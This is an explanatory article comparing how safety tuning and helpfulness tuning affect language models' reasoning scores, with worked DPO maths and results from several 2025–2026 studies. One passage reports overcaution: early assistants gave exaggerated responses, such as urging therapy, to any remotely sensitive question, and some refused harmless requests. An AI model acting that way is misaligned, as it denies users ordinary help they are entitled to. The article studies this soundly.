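# Why safety-focused preference tuning can degrade general reasoning more than helpfulness tuning

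## What is being compared: safety tuning, helpfulness tuning and general reasoning

Developers use safety tuning and helpfulness tuning to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. Safety tuning favours refusing harmful requests and avoiding harmful content. Helpfulness tuning favours useful, correct and complete answers to ordinary requests. Most commercial assistants go through both. Either can also unintentionally change other abilities, such as solving mathematics problems. Some research groups have found that safety training can lower reasoning scores, while helpfulness tuning usually lowers them little, if at all. The difference could come from the goal of the training, the text in the training data, the training method, or the way the tests count a refusal.

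Researchers use the phrase "alignment tax" for any loss of general ability that alignment training causes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper on language models to use the phrase, described a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. It tested this without preference data, by running the same evaluations with and without a prompt of fourteen polite, accurate conversations. With the prompt, small models wrote worse Python code, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) wrote better code. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) looked for the tax after actual training and again found losses in small models and "bonuses" in the two largest. That training combined helpfulness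 and harmlessness, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The safety tax is the part of the alignment tax that safety tuning causes, measured here as the change in reasoning scores.

### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, a network learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, points out that a base model continues a user's text instead of answering it. Given a quiz question, it may well produce more quiz questions.

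In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trainers collect prompts with good answers and raise the probability of each answer, token by token. The model gets no rejected answer for contrast. Training a model to copy refusals is therefore different from training it to prefer refusals over compliance, even if the refusals are identical. Much of the evidence on safety training comes from SFT.

Preference tuning starts with a person or another model reading two answers to a prompt and marking the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then training a reward model, then optimizing against that reward model. The reward model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score, $r(x,y)$. Trainers fit it to the marked comparisons, modeling the probability that people prefer answer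 $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Left alone, this process can wander into strange text that the reward model overrates. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

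$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the reference's, averaged over answers that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized, so a higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty can be very small. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and since their divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty came to less than a tenth of a reward point.

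*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model. In the exact solution to the objective above, the best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This equation can be rearranged to write the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Trainers can therefore fit the language model to the labelled pairs directly. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO trains on answers the model writes during training.

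Another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the learned reward with a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the open Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes, which run SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. According to notes from the newsletter Interconnects, recipes from 2025 centre on large-scale reinforcement learning, and some 2026 recipes train many specialist models and merge them. An experiment that adds one safety stage to a finished assistant therefore simplifies what a large developer does.

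### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

Write $\ell(y)$ for the log-probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the one that the reference model gives. For one pair, with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the margin $h$ is the change in the log-probability gap between them since the reference model:

$$h=\big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big]-\big[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

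The training loss is the average over all pairs. Each step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$ in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is the gradient weight, which shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −58. Training begins with the model equal to its reference, so the scaled margin $\beta h$ is 0, the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.693$ and the gradient weight is 0.5. Some steps later, the trained model gives the two answers −55 and −63. The gap has gone from −2 to 8, so $h=10$. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the scaled margin is 1, the loss is about 0.313 and the weight is about 0.269, a little more than half its starting value.

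With $\beta=0.05$, the same movement gives a scaled margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, and the model would need to reach $h=20$ to lower the loss to 0.313. A low $\beta$ therefore allows more movement in DPO too, although its loss has no separate penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the reference model. The constraint is soft. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training on an easy pair does not stop at a fixed distance.

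The loss also depends only on the gap. If the two log-probabilities had ended at −62 and −70, $h$ would still be 10, but the preferred answer would be less likely than before training. The lost probability would have gone to text that appears in neither answer and that no annotator has judged.

### What the two kinds of pairs contain

Askell and colleagues define a helpful assistant as one that clearly attempts any harmless task, as concisely and efficiently as possible. A harmless assistant avoids offensive content and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. The following made-up pairs illustrate the two goals.

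| | Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pair | How can I read my flatmate's private messages without her noticing? | I can't help with reading her messages in secret. If something worries you, try asking her. | Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked, then link her account to your laptop. |
| Helpfulness pair | A shop cuts a £40 coat by 25%, then takes off another 10%. What does it cost? | The first cut leaves £30. Ten per cent of £30 is £3, so the coat costs £27. | The cuts add up to 35%, so the coat costs £26. |

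Choosing between answers of £27 and £26 takes arithmetic, while preferring a refusal only takes recognizing that the request is bad. Bai and colleagues argue from experience that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and they expect this behavior to be easier to learn than helpfulness. Some of their early models gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. Over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, is the extreme form of this problem.

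Public datasets for safety and helpfulness tuning differ in more than their goals, starting with their prompts. To build HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to seek help in one set of conversations and provoke harm in another. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* that the helpful and harmless portions of this dataset share under 1% of their prompts. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) used language models to write most of the prompts to fit 19 categories of harm, such as cybercrime and privacy violation. General-purpose datasets contain little of this material. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rates 95 to 98% of the content in the open DPO datasets it examines as safe.

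Lengths also differ. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives average lengths in tokens for several datasets. Its HH-RLHF entry has the same number of pairs that *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists for the helpful half alone.

| Dataset | Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (30K version) | 21.5 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful half | 160.4 | 82.2 | 73.6 |
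| UltraFeedback | 161.5 | 279.5 | 211.1 |

UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset, has preferred answers four times as long as those in PKU-SafeRLHF. But preferred answers in the helpful half of HH-RLHF are also short, so a dataset's goal does not alone determine their length. A study that compares PKU-SafeRLHF with UltraFeedback therefore compares short answers with long ones as much as safety with helpfulness. The variety of answers also depends partly on how the dataset is built. Refusals tend to follow a few set patterns, but Ji and colleagues sampled ten extra answers per prompt and kept those least similar to each other.

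The source of the preference labels differs by dataset. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in one task and the more *harmful* answer in the other. The harmlessness data therefore show what to avoid, and Bai and colleagues concluded that their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while people and AI jointly labelled PKU-SafeRLHF. In one part of the Olmo 3 data, a 32-billion-parameter model writes the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes the rejected one, so no judge is needed.

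Datasets also differ in how easily a model can tell the two answers apart. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that the answers within a pair are much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. *HARC* (2026) builds its safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF by keeping only prompts with exactly one safe and one unsafe answer, so the two answers contrast sharply. The clearest figures come from Bhandari and colleagues, who ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for each goal and measured the scaled margin on held-out pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF the average was 14.071 for harmlessness and 0.622 for helpfulness. On HH-RLHF it was 0.925 and 0.731. The large gap between the two goals is therefore specific to PKU-SafeRLHF rather than a general property of harmlessness data. At a margin of 14 the gradient weight is below one in a million, so further training on such a pair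 barely changes the model.

### The tests, and LoRA

"General reasoning" is shorthand for scores on a handful of tests:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects. It measures knowledge as much as reasoning.
- GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems.
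- GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to resist a web search.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 15 hard questions per paper, each with a whole number as its answer.

One question on a single AIME exam is worth 6.7 percentage points, so a small drop means little without repeated runs. Starting models may also have been trained on questions similar to those in the test. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the training portions of GSM8K and MATH among the RLVR data of the models it studies. When later tuning lowers such a model's GSM8K score, some of the loss could be in skill at that question format rather than general reasoning. Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

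Many of the experiments save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, LoRA at rank 16 adds the product of two thin matrices with 131,072 entries in total, under 1% of the original. The HARC safety run is typical in size, with rank 16, 3,000 pairs and about 188 steps. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA at rank 64 was nearly indistinguishable from training all the weights, so using LoRA does not by itself guarantee that a model has changed little.

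### The comparison as a difference of two differences

Let $R$ stand for a reasoning score. The quantity in question is the change after safety tuning minus the change after helpfulness tuning:

$$D=(R_{\text{safety}}-R_{\text{start}})-(R_{\text{helpful}}-R_{\text{start}})$$

A negative $D$ means that safety tuning had a worse effect on reasoning than helpfulness tuning. When both runs start from the same model, $R_{\text{start}}$ cancels and $D$ is the difference between the two tuned models' scores, which doesn't show how much each run changed the starting score. Suppose a model starts at 60. If safety tuning takes it to 54 and helpfulness tuning takes it to 61, $D$ is −7, mostly because of a safety tax. If safety tuning leaves it at 60 and helpfulness tuning raises it to 67, $D$ is again −7, but the safety tax is zero. A study therefore has to report both changes, and $D$ cannot be calculated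 without a helpfulness run.

The two runs should also match in data size and number of training steps. Reasoning scores can differ even between datasets with no safety focus. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO from the same SFT model on 14 preference datasets. The model's reasoning average was 47.8 before DPO, 46.4 after training on Capybara (about 7,600 general dialogues), and 50.9 after training on UltraFeedback (60,908 pairs) with labels that averaged several separate ratings. The quality of the preferred answers is harder to match, because a polite refusal and a worked solution cannot be rated on a common scale. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that this quality matters most for DPO results.

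The comparison also depends on how far each run moves the model from the reference. The DPO paper compares methods by the reward they reach at a given KL divergence, since a slightly higher reward is no clear gain if it requires a much larger divergence. Losses in reasoning should be compared the same way. Using the same $\beta$ does not ensure equal divergence, as the margins of 14.071 and 0.622 suggest. Divergence also depends on the prompts, so a model can move far on harmful requests and hardly at all on algebra. The drawback of matching on divergence is that, if safety tuning inherently moves a model further, the comparison hides part of its effect. Developers therefore need the unmatched figure when choosing a recipe, but finding the cause requires the matched one.

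The data from Ji and colleagues allow something close to a controlled experiment, because each pair of answers has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so only the label changes while the prompt and answers stay fixed. But the prompts come from categories of harm, so the helpfulness label often favours the fuller answer to a request that the model ought to refuse, whereas helpfulness tuning normally uses ordinary requests.

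## Reasoning scores before and after safety training

The simplest way to look for a safety tax is to test a model before and after safety training, which measures $R_{\text{safety}}-R_{\text{start}}$ without a helpfulness run. In 2025, four research groups did this with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. All four used SFT on safe replies, not preference tuning, and their results range from a loss of 31 points to a small gain. Bai and colleagues used preference tuning in 2022, but on older models.

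### The Safety Tax experiments

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses. Its starting point was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that another group had built from the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct by SFT on worked solutions. That training had made the model much better at hard problems but much less safe. It gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset, compared with 16.7% for the chat model.

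To make the model safe again, Huang and colleagues trained all its weights for five epochs (passes through the data), separately on each of two datasets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. In DirectRefusal, every reply opens with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other dataset was a sample from SafeChain, in which the replies contain several paragraphs of reasoning about the request before the refusal.

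| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| After the SafeChain sample | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut the reasoning average by almost half, to below the level of the chat model. On MATH-500, the number of correct answers fell from 458 to 244, a drop far too large to be chance. It is less clear what the model lost, because a refusal, a missing answer and a wrong calculation all score zero, and the training had taught the model to stop thinking after six words.

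Training on the SafeChain sample lowered the average score by 7.09 points, but this figure is less certain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the model solved 12 before the training and 9 after it. Because the average weights each test equally, those three problems account for almost half of the loss. If every question is weighted equally, accuracy across all three tests fell from about 80.5% to 75.3%. That gap is about 2.4 standard errors if the questions are independent, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

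Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, two more models built from the same chat model, this time reporting only GPQA scores. The second is one of the smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reproduce the worked answers of its large reasoning model, R1.

| GPQA score (harmful answers) | Before | After DirectRefusal | After the SafeChain sample |
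|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 (60.4%) | 35.35 (0.8%) | 51.52 (30.8%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 (50.7%) | 40.40 (6.3%) | 54.55 (42.1%) |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 (29.5%) | 34.85 (1.2%) | 41.41 (30.5%) |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered each additional model's reasoning accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the R1-distilled model's accuracy by only one point, or two questions. LIMO-32B lost eight points after training on SafeChain, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly. Huang and colleagues describe a seemingly unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning. The LIMO-32B result fits that description poorly because the model lost reasoning accuracy without becoming safer.

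### Studies that found small losses

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, also used 1,000 examples, five epochs and SFT of all the weights, but found an average loss of 1.1 points. They put far more work into the data. They gave R1 about 41,000 harmful requests, each with the safety policy that applied to it, and R1 wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each. GPT-4o then graded every reply on safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Of these, 2,368 replies got full marks on all three, and the group cut these to 1,000 to balance the topics and sources.

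They trained five R1-distilled models on the result. The reasoning average covers AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA, HumanEval (a programming test), and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

| Model size | Safe responses (%) | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 → 90.3 | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4 → 93.3 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| 8B | 55.7 → 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5 → 95.6 | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| 32B | 68.4 → 96.1 | 74.8 → 76.1 |

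Even the 1.1-point figure may overstate the loss. About three-fifths of it comes from AIME, where the five models together solved five fewer problems in 150 attempts. Scores rose by an average of 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, which is the most precise of the tests because it has 12,102 questions.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) varied the training more systematically in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They usually ran SFT on 1,000 safe replies to harmful requests that they had wrapped in jailbreak templates (text designed to get past a model's refusals), plus 100 replies to harmless requests. They measured reasoning with MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

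Zhang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. Reasoning scores stayed stable throughout, while 1,000 examples made the model much safer than 100 did. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, mattered more. They tried rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ and found the best balance between safety and reasoning at $5\times10^{-6}$. Higher rates markedly lowered reasoning scores and also left the model easier to attack.

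They ran these tests of data size and learning rate only on the 7B model, which was unusually robust. Its average never fell by more than one point with any of the six kinds of safety reply they tried. By contrast, after training on replies written under a prompt designed to prevent hesitation over harmful requests, R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 47.2 to 41.9 and Qwen3-14B from 80.0 to 76.6, though R1-Distill-Qwen-32B barely changed. Zhang and colleagues call reasoning "largely unaffected" by this training, which understates the drops in two of the four models.

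One of their datasets nearly repeats the DirectRefusal experiment. It pairs every harmful request with an empty thought and the same one-line apology. The 7B model's average stayed at 58.4 and the 8B model lost about three points, but Qwen3-14B fell from 80.0 to 66.8 and the 32B model from 73.5 to 54.4. So a separate group also found that uniform refusals can cause large losses.

Those two losses fell on different kinds of test. Qwen3-14B dropped from 63.9 to 25.9 on LiveCodeBench but kept its AIME score and nearly all of its MATH-500 score. The 32B model fell from 92.2 to 52.2 on MATH-500, while its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. It is more likely that each model stopped reasoning, or stopped giving a usable answer, on certain kinds of prompt than that the training damaged reasoning in general, which should have lowered both math and coding scores. The scores alone can't confirm this.

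### The dispute over SafeChain

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the *SafeChain* dataset to train models for safety without the loss of reasoning ability. They had a 70-billion-parameter R1-distilled model answer 50,000 prompts from an existing safety dataset, five times each. They kept a prompt only if an automatic safety classifier passed all five responses, then picked one response at random. This left 40,000 examples with full chains of thought. More than half of the remaining prompts, 22,112, are harmless.

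They trained two R1-distilled models on this data for two epochs and concluded that the training preserved performance on all six of their mathematics and coding tests. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same prompts with GPT-3.5's answers, which contain no long chain of thought.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Safe on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
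| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| After GPT-3.5 answers | 79.4 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| After SafeChain | 83.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.6 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| After GPT-3.5 answers | 70.0 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 17.4 | 98.1 |
| After SafeChain | 83.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 |

On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, training on the GPT-3.5 answers made both models far safer than training on SafeChain did, but it cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. SafeChain left those scores intact, which supports the main claim that it preserved reasoning. "Preserved" is still a little too strong, since the 8B model lost 3.4 points on MATH-500 and the 7B model solved two fewer AIME problems.

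Some of the apparent gains are also suspect. HumanEval scores for the 7B model rose by more than 20 points with either dataset, including the one that lowered its other coding score. This is probably because the starting score was too low. Jiang and colleagues measured 39.0 for the original model, while Wang and colleagues measured 73.8. Jiang and colleagues used a penalty for repeated text in their coding tests, which may have hurt the original model more than the retrained ones.

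Huang and colleagues present their result as contradicting the claim that training on SafeChain data preserves reasoning, but their test was quite different from the original. They used 1,000 examples, all plainly harmful requests, whereas most of the original prompts are harmless. Their learning rate was five times as high, and their main model, s1.1-32B, was not one of the R1-distilled models that SafeChain was designed for. On the R1-distilled model they did test, the GPQA score fell by one point, so the two groups hardly disagree about that model.

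Wang and colleagues also tested SafeChain, using a random sample of 1,000 examples and the full 40,000. The 7B model's average score went from 60.4 to 60.6 with the small sample and to 59.7 with the full set. The 1.5B model's average fell from 44.2 to 41.3 and 40.0, but AIME again inflates the drop. Without AIME, the smaller model lost about 1.1 points with either amount of data. SafeChain seems to lower R1-distilled models' reasoning scores only slightly on average, though it makes the models only moderately safer.

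### How much the measurements vary

Differences of one to three points between these studies mean little, because the groups don't even agree on the scores of the original models.

| Untouched model | Test | Jiang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 83.4 | 86.2 | 93.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 49.2 |
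| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 86.6 | 81.0 | 63.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 39.2 |

Part of the variation comes from how each group generated answers. Two groups always took the model's most probable next token, while Zhang and colleagues sampled with some randomness and averaged four attempts at each AIME problem. Comparing a model's scores before and after safety training under the same settings removes some, but not all, of this variation.

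Two groups measured how safety training changed the STAR-1 models' reasoning scores, using different sets of tests, and got opposite results for the two model sizes. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of 3.0 points for their 7B model and a gain of 1.3 for their 32B model. Zhang and colleagues tested STAR-1 models of the same sizes and found a gain of 0.5 for the 7B model (58.4 to 58.9) and a loss of 2.9 for the 32B model (73.5 to 70.6). An average loss of 1.1 points is therefore probably too small for these tests to measure.

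### Why some losses were so much larger

Measurement differences can't explain a 40-point drop. All four groups ran MATH-500, so its scores are the most direct way to compare their training data. Each group measured unsafe answers with its own tests, so those results can be compared only within a row.

| Training replies | Model | Unsafe answers (%) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-word thought, then refusal (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | 60.4 → 0.8 | 91.6 → 48.8 |
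| Empty thought, fixed apology (Zhang and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0 → 26.7 | 92.2 → 52.2 |
| GPT-3.5 answers (Jiang and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.4 → 1.9 | 86.6 → 70.0 |
| Brief reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0 → 1.3 | 92.2 → 91.8 |
| SafeChain sample (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | 60.4 → 30.8 | 91.6 → 87.4 |
| Full SafeChain (Jiang and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.4 → 37.7 | 86.6 → 83.2 |
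| STAR-1 (Wang and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.6 → 3.9 | 90.6 → 90.0 |

The three largest losses all followed training on replies with little or no reasoning. Such training isn't enough on its own to cause a large loss, since the fixed apology lowered the 7B and 14B models' MATH-500 scores by only about two points. But none of the datasets with real reasoning about the request caused a comparable loss.

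Length seems to matter less than whether the reply contains any reasoning. The brief-reasoning replies average about 155 tokens, compared with 17 for the fixed apology and almost 400 for the replies written under the prompt against hesitation. Training on the brief-reasoning replies kept the 32B model's scores where they started. Huang and colleagues also suggest that training harms reasoning less when the text resembles what the model already writes. This would explain why SafeChain, written by an R1-distilled model, lowered the scores of their R1-distilled model so little.

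The learning rate probably contributed to the losses in *Safety Tax*. Huang and colleagues used $5\times10^{-5}$, five times the rate in *STAR-1* and *SafeChain* and ten times what Zhang and colleagues recommend. That rate is within the range where Zhang's group saw a 7B model's reasoning decline, even when the training replies contained reasoning. But nobody reran the s1.1-32B experiment at a lower rate, so we don't know how much of the loss the learning rate caused. It can't explain the difference between DirectRefusal and the SafeChain sample, because both runs used the same rate.

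The number of epochs explains very little, since *Safety Tax* and *STAR-1* both used five and got very different results. The total amount of training doesn't explain much either. STAR-1 involves only about 40 weight updates, because each update averages over 128 examples. Jiang and colleagues' listed settings imply about 10,000 updates, unless they combined several batches into each one, yet their SafeChain models kept most of their scores.

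Across the studies, larger safety gains did not consistently come with larger reasoning losses. Within *Safety Tax* and within *SafeChain*, the dataset that improved safety more also lowered reasoning scores more. But STAR-1 and the brief-reasoning data removed most unsafe answers with almost no measurable loss in reasoning, whereas the fixed apology improved the 32B model's safety less and lowered its MATH-500 score by 40 points. The large losses therefore seem to result from particular ways of teaching refusal, rather than being an unavoidable effect of making a model safer.

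### An earlier result on model size

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness together lowered accuracy in small models and raised it in large ones. They averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, the science questions of ARC and the trivia questions of TriviaQA. The 13B and 52B models improved on zero-shot tests, in which the prompt contains only the question, but did about as well as before on few-shot tests, in which the prompt also includes solved examples.

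The gain may therefore have come partly from understanding what the question asked for, which solved examples also make clear. Test format also played a part, because Bai and colleagues listed the possible answers in their multiple-choice prompts, which they note tends to help large models and hurt small ones. The conversations behind the preference data came mostly from 52B models, so the training text was more natural for the largest model than for the others.

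The same pattern appeared in programming. Among models already trained on Python code, RLHF lowered the HumanEval scores of small models and raised those of larger ones, even though the preference data contained very little code. The improvements were modest, and adding a few code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

Bai and colleagues warned that research on small models alone could mislead people about large ones. In the newer SFT experiments, size doesn't offer the same protection. With the fixed apology, Zhang and colleagues measured an average loss of zero at 7B, 2.9 points at 8B, 13.2 at 14B and 19.1 at 32B. The loss grew with model size, but these models come from different families, so this isn't a clean test of size. The tests also differ, since those from 2022 mostly need a short answer from knowledge or common sense, while AIME and LiveCodeBench need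 long chains of reasoning, which training on short refusals is more likely to disrupt.

### Loss and cause

Comparing scores before and after safety training can show that a loss occurred. The MATH-500 collapse in *Safety Tax* is much larger than chance would explain, and the similar collapse after training on fixed apologies suggests that the loss is not specific to one model or research group.

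This result can't establish that safety content was responsible, because any further training on 1,000 short, repetitive replies might have done the same damage. A control run would need equally short and uniform replies on a harmless subject, such as "I should look this up!" followed by a one-line answer. None of the four groups reports such a run. The closest is the GPT-3.5 dataset from Jiang and colleagues, which suggests that safety content wasn't the main cause. It uses the same prompts as SafeChain, most of them harmless, so the models were largely learning to answer ordinary requests without long reasoning. They still lost more than half of their LiveCodeBench scores. But the GPT-3.5 replies may also contain firmer refusals than SafeChain's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing reasoning.

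The size of these losses is also weak evidence of how much DPO or RLHF would lower reasoning scores, because SFT only teaches a model to copy refusals. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to train R1 to be helpful and harmless.

These experiments also don't include the helpfulness run that $D$ requires. Training s1.1-32B on 1,000 helpful but equally short answers might have lowered its reasoning scores as much as DirectRefusal did. Open training recipes such as Tülu 3 allow a more realistic test, because anyone can remove the safety examples from the full mixture, train again and compare the two models. This comparison measures how much safety data lowers reasoning scores as part of a normal recipe, but measuring $D$ would require replacing the safety examples with the same number of helpfulness examples.

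## Direct comparisons of safety tuning with helpfulness and other objectives

Published experiments tend to include only part of what $D$ requires. Two studies from 2026 use DPO for both safety and helpfulness but measure preferences or behavior, not reasoning. Two others test reasoning after preference tuning, but neither trains a model on safety data alone. A fifth uses SFT to compare safety training with training on code and finance.

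### Training for one goal, then the other

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether preference tuning for a second goal erases what a model learned for the first. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and rank-32 LoRA, first for one goal and then for the other, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. In the safety experiments, each stage used up to 9,000 pairs, one epoch and a $\beta$ of 0.3, so both goals got the same amount of training.

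They report two measures on 1,000 held-out pairs, both relative to the original model. The margin is the average of $\beta h$. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs for which the gap between the preferred and rejected answers has grown, so 50% means no overall change. These are the results on HH-RLHF:

| Training so far | Helpfulness margin (accuracy) | Harmlessness margin (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
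| Helpfulness only | 0.731 (66.1%) | −0.362 (41.1%) |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.228 (55.4%) | 0.609 (59.7%) |
| Harmlessness only | −0.508 (38.1%) | 0.925 (67.0%) |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.283 (57.8%) | 0.707 (61.4%) |

Later harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, while later helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by only 23.6%. A small part of this difference arises because the helpfulness margin was smaller to begin with. Preference accuracy fell by 10.7 points for helpfulness and 5.6 points for harmlessness.

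In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether it came first or second. Helpfulness training lowered the harmlessness margin by 0.36 when it came first and 0.22 when it came second. The model that learned harmlessness first finished slightly ahead on both goals. But the paper lists only one random seed, so the smaller differences could be noise.

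Harmlessness training reduced helpfulness unevenly. The margin rose on 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs and fell on most of the rest. It fell most on the quarter of pairs that the model had separated most clearly before this training, while the average margin on the hardest quarter hardly changed.

The results on PKU-SafeRLHF look quite different:

| Training so far | Helpfulness margin (accuracy) | Harmlessness margin (accuracy) |
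|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.622 (67.3%) | 1.318 (73.5%) |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 1.230 (57.4%) | 13.184 (95.4%) |
| Harmlessness only | 0.761 (51.4%) | 14.071 (95.6%) |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 1.575 (58.7%) | 16.930 (95.9%) |

Here, later harmlessness training doubled the average helpfulness margin but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 9.9 points. The average can rise while accuracy falls because a few pairs with very large gains can outweigh many small losses. Bhandari and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy as the clearer evidence and conclude that the model lost some of its preference for helpful answers. Later helpfulness training did not measurably reduce harmlessness accuracy, which stayed at about 96%.

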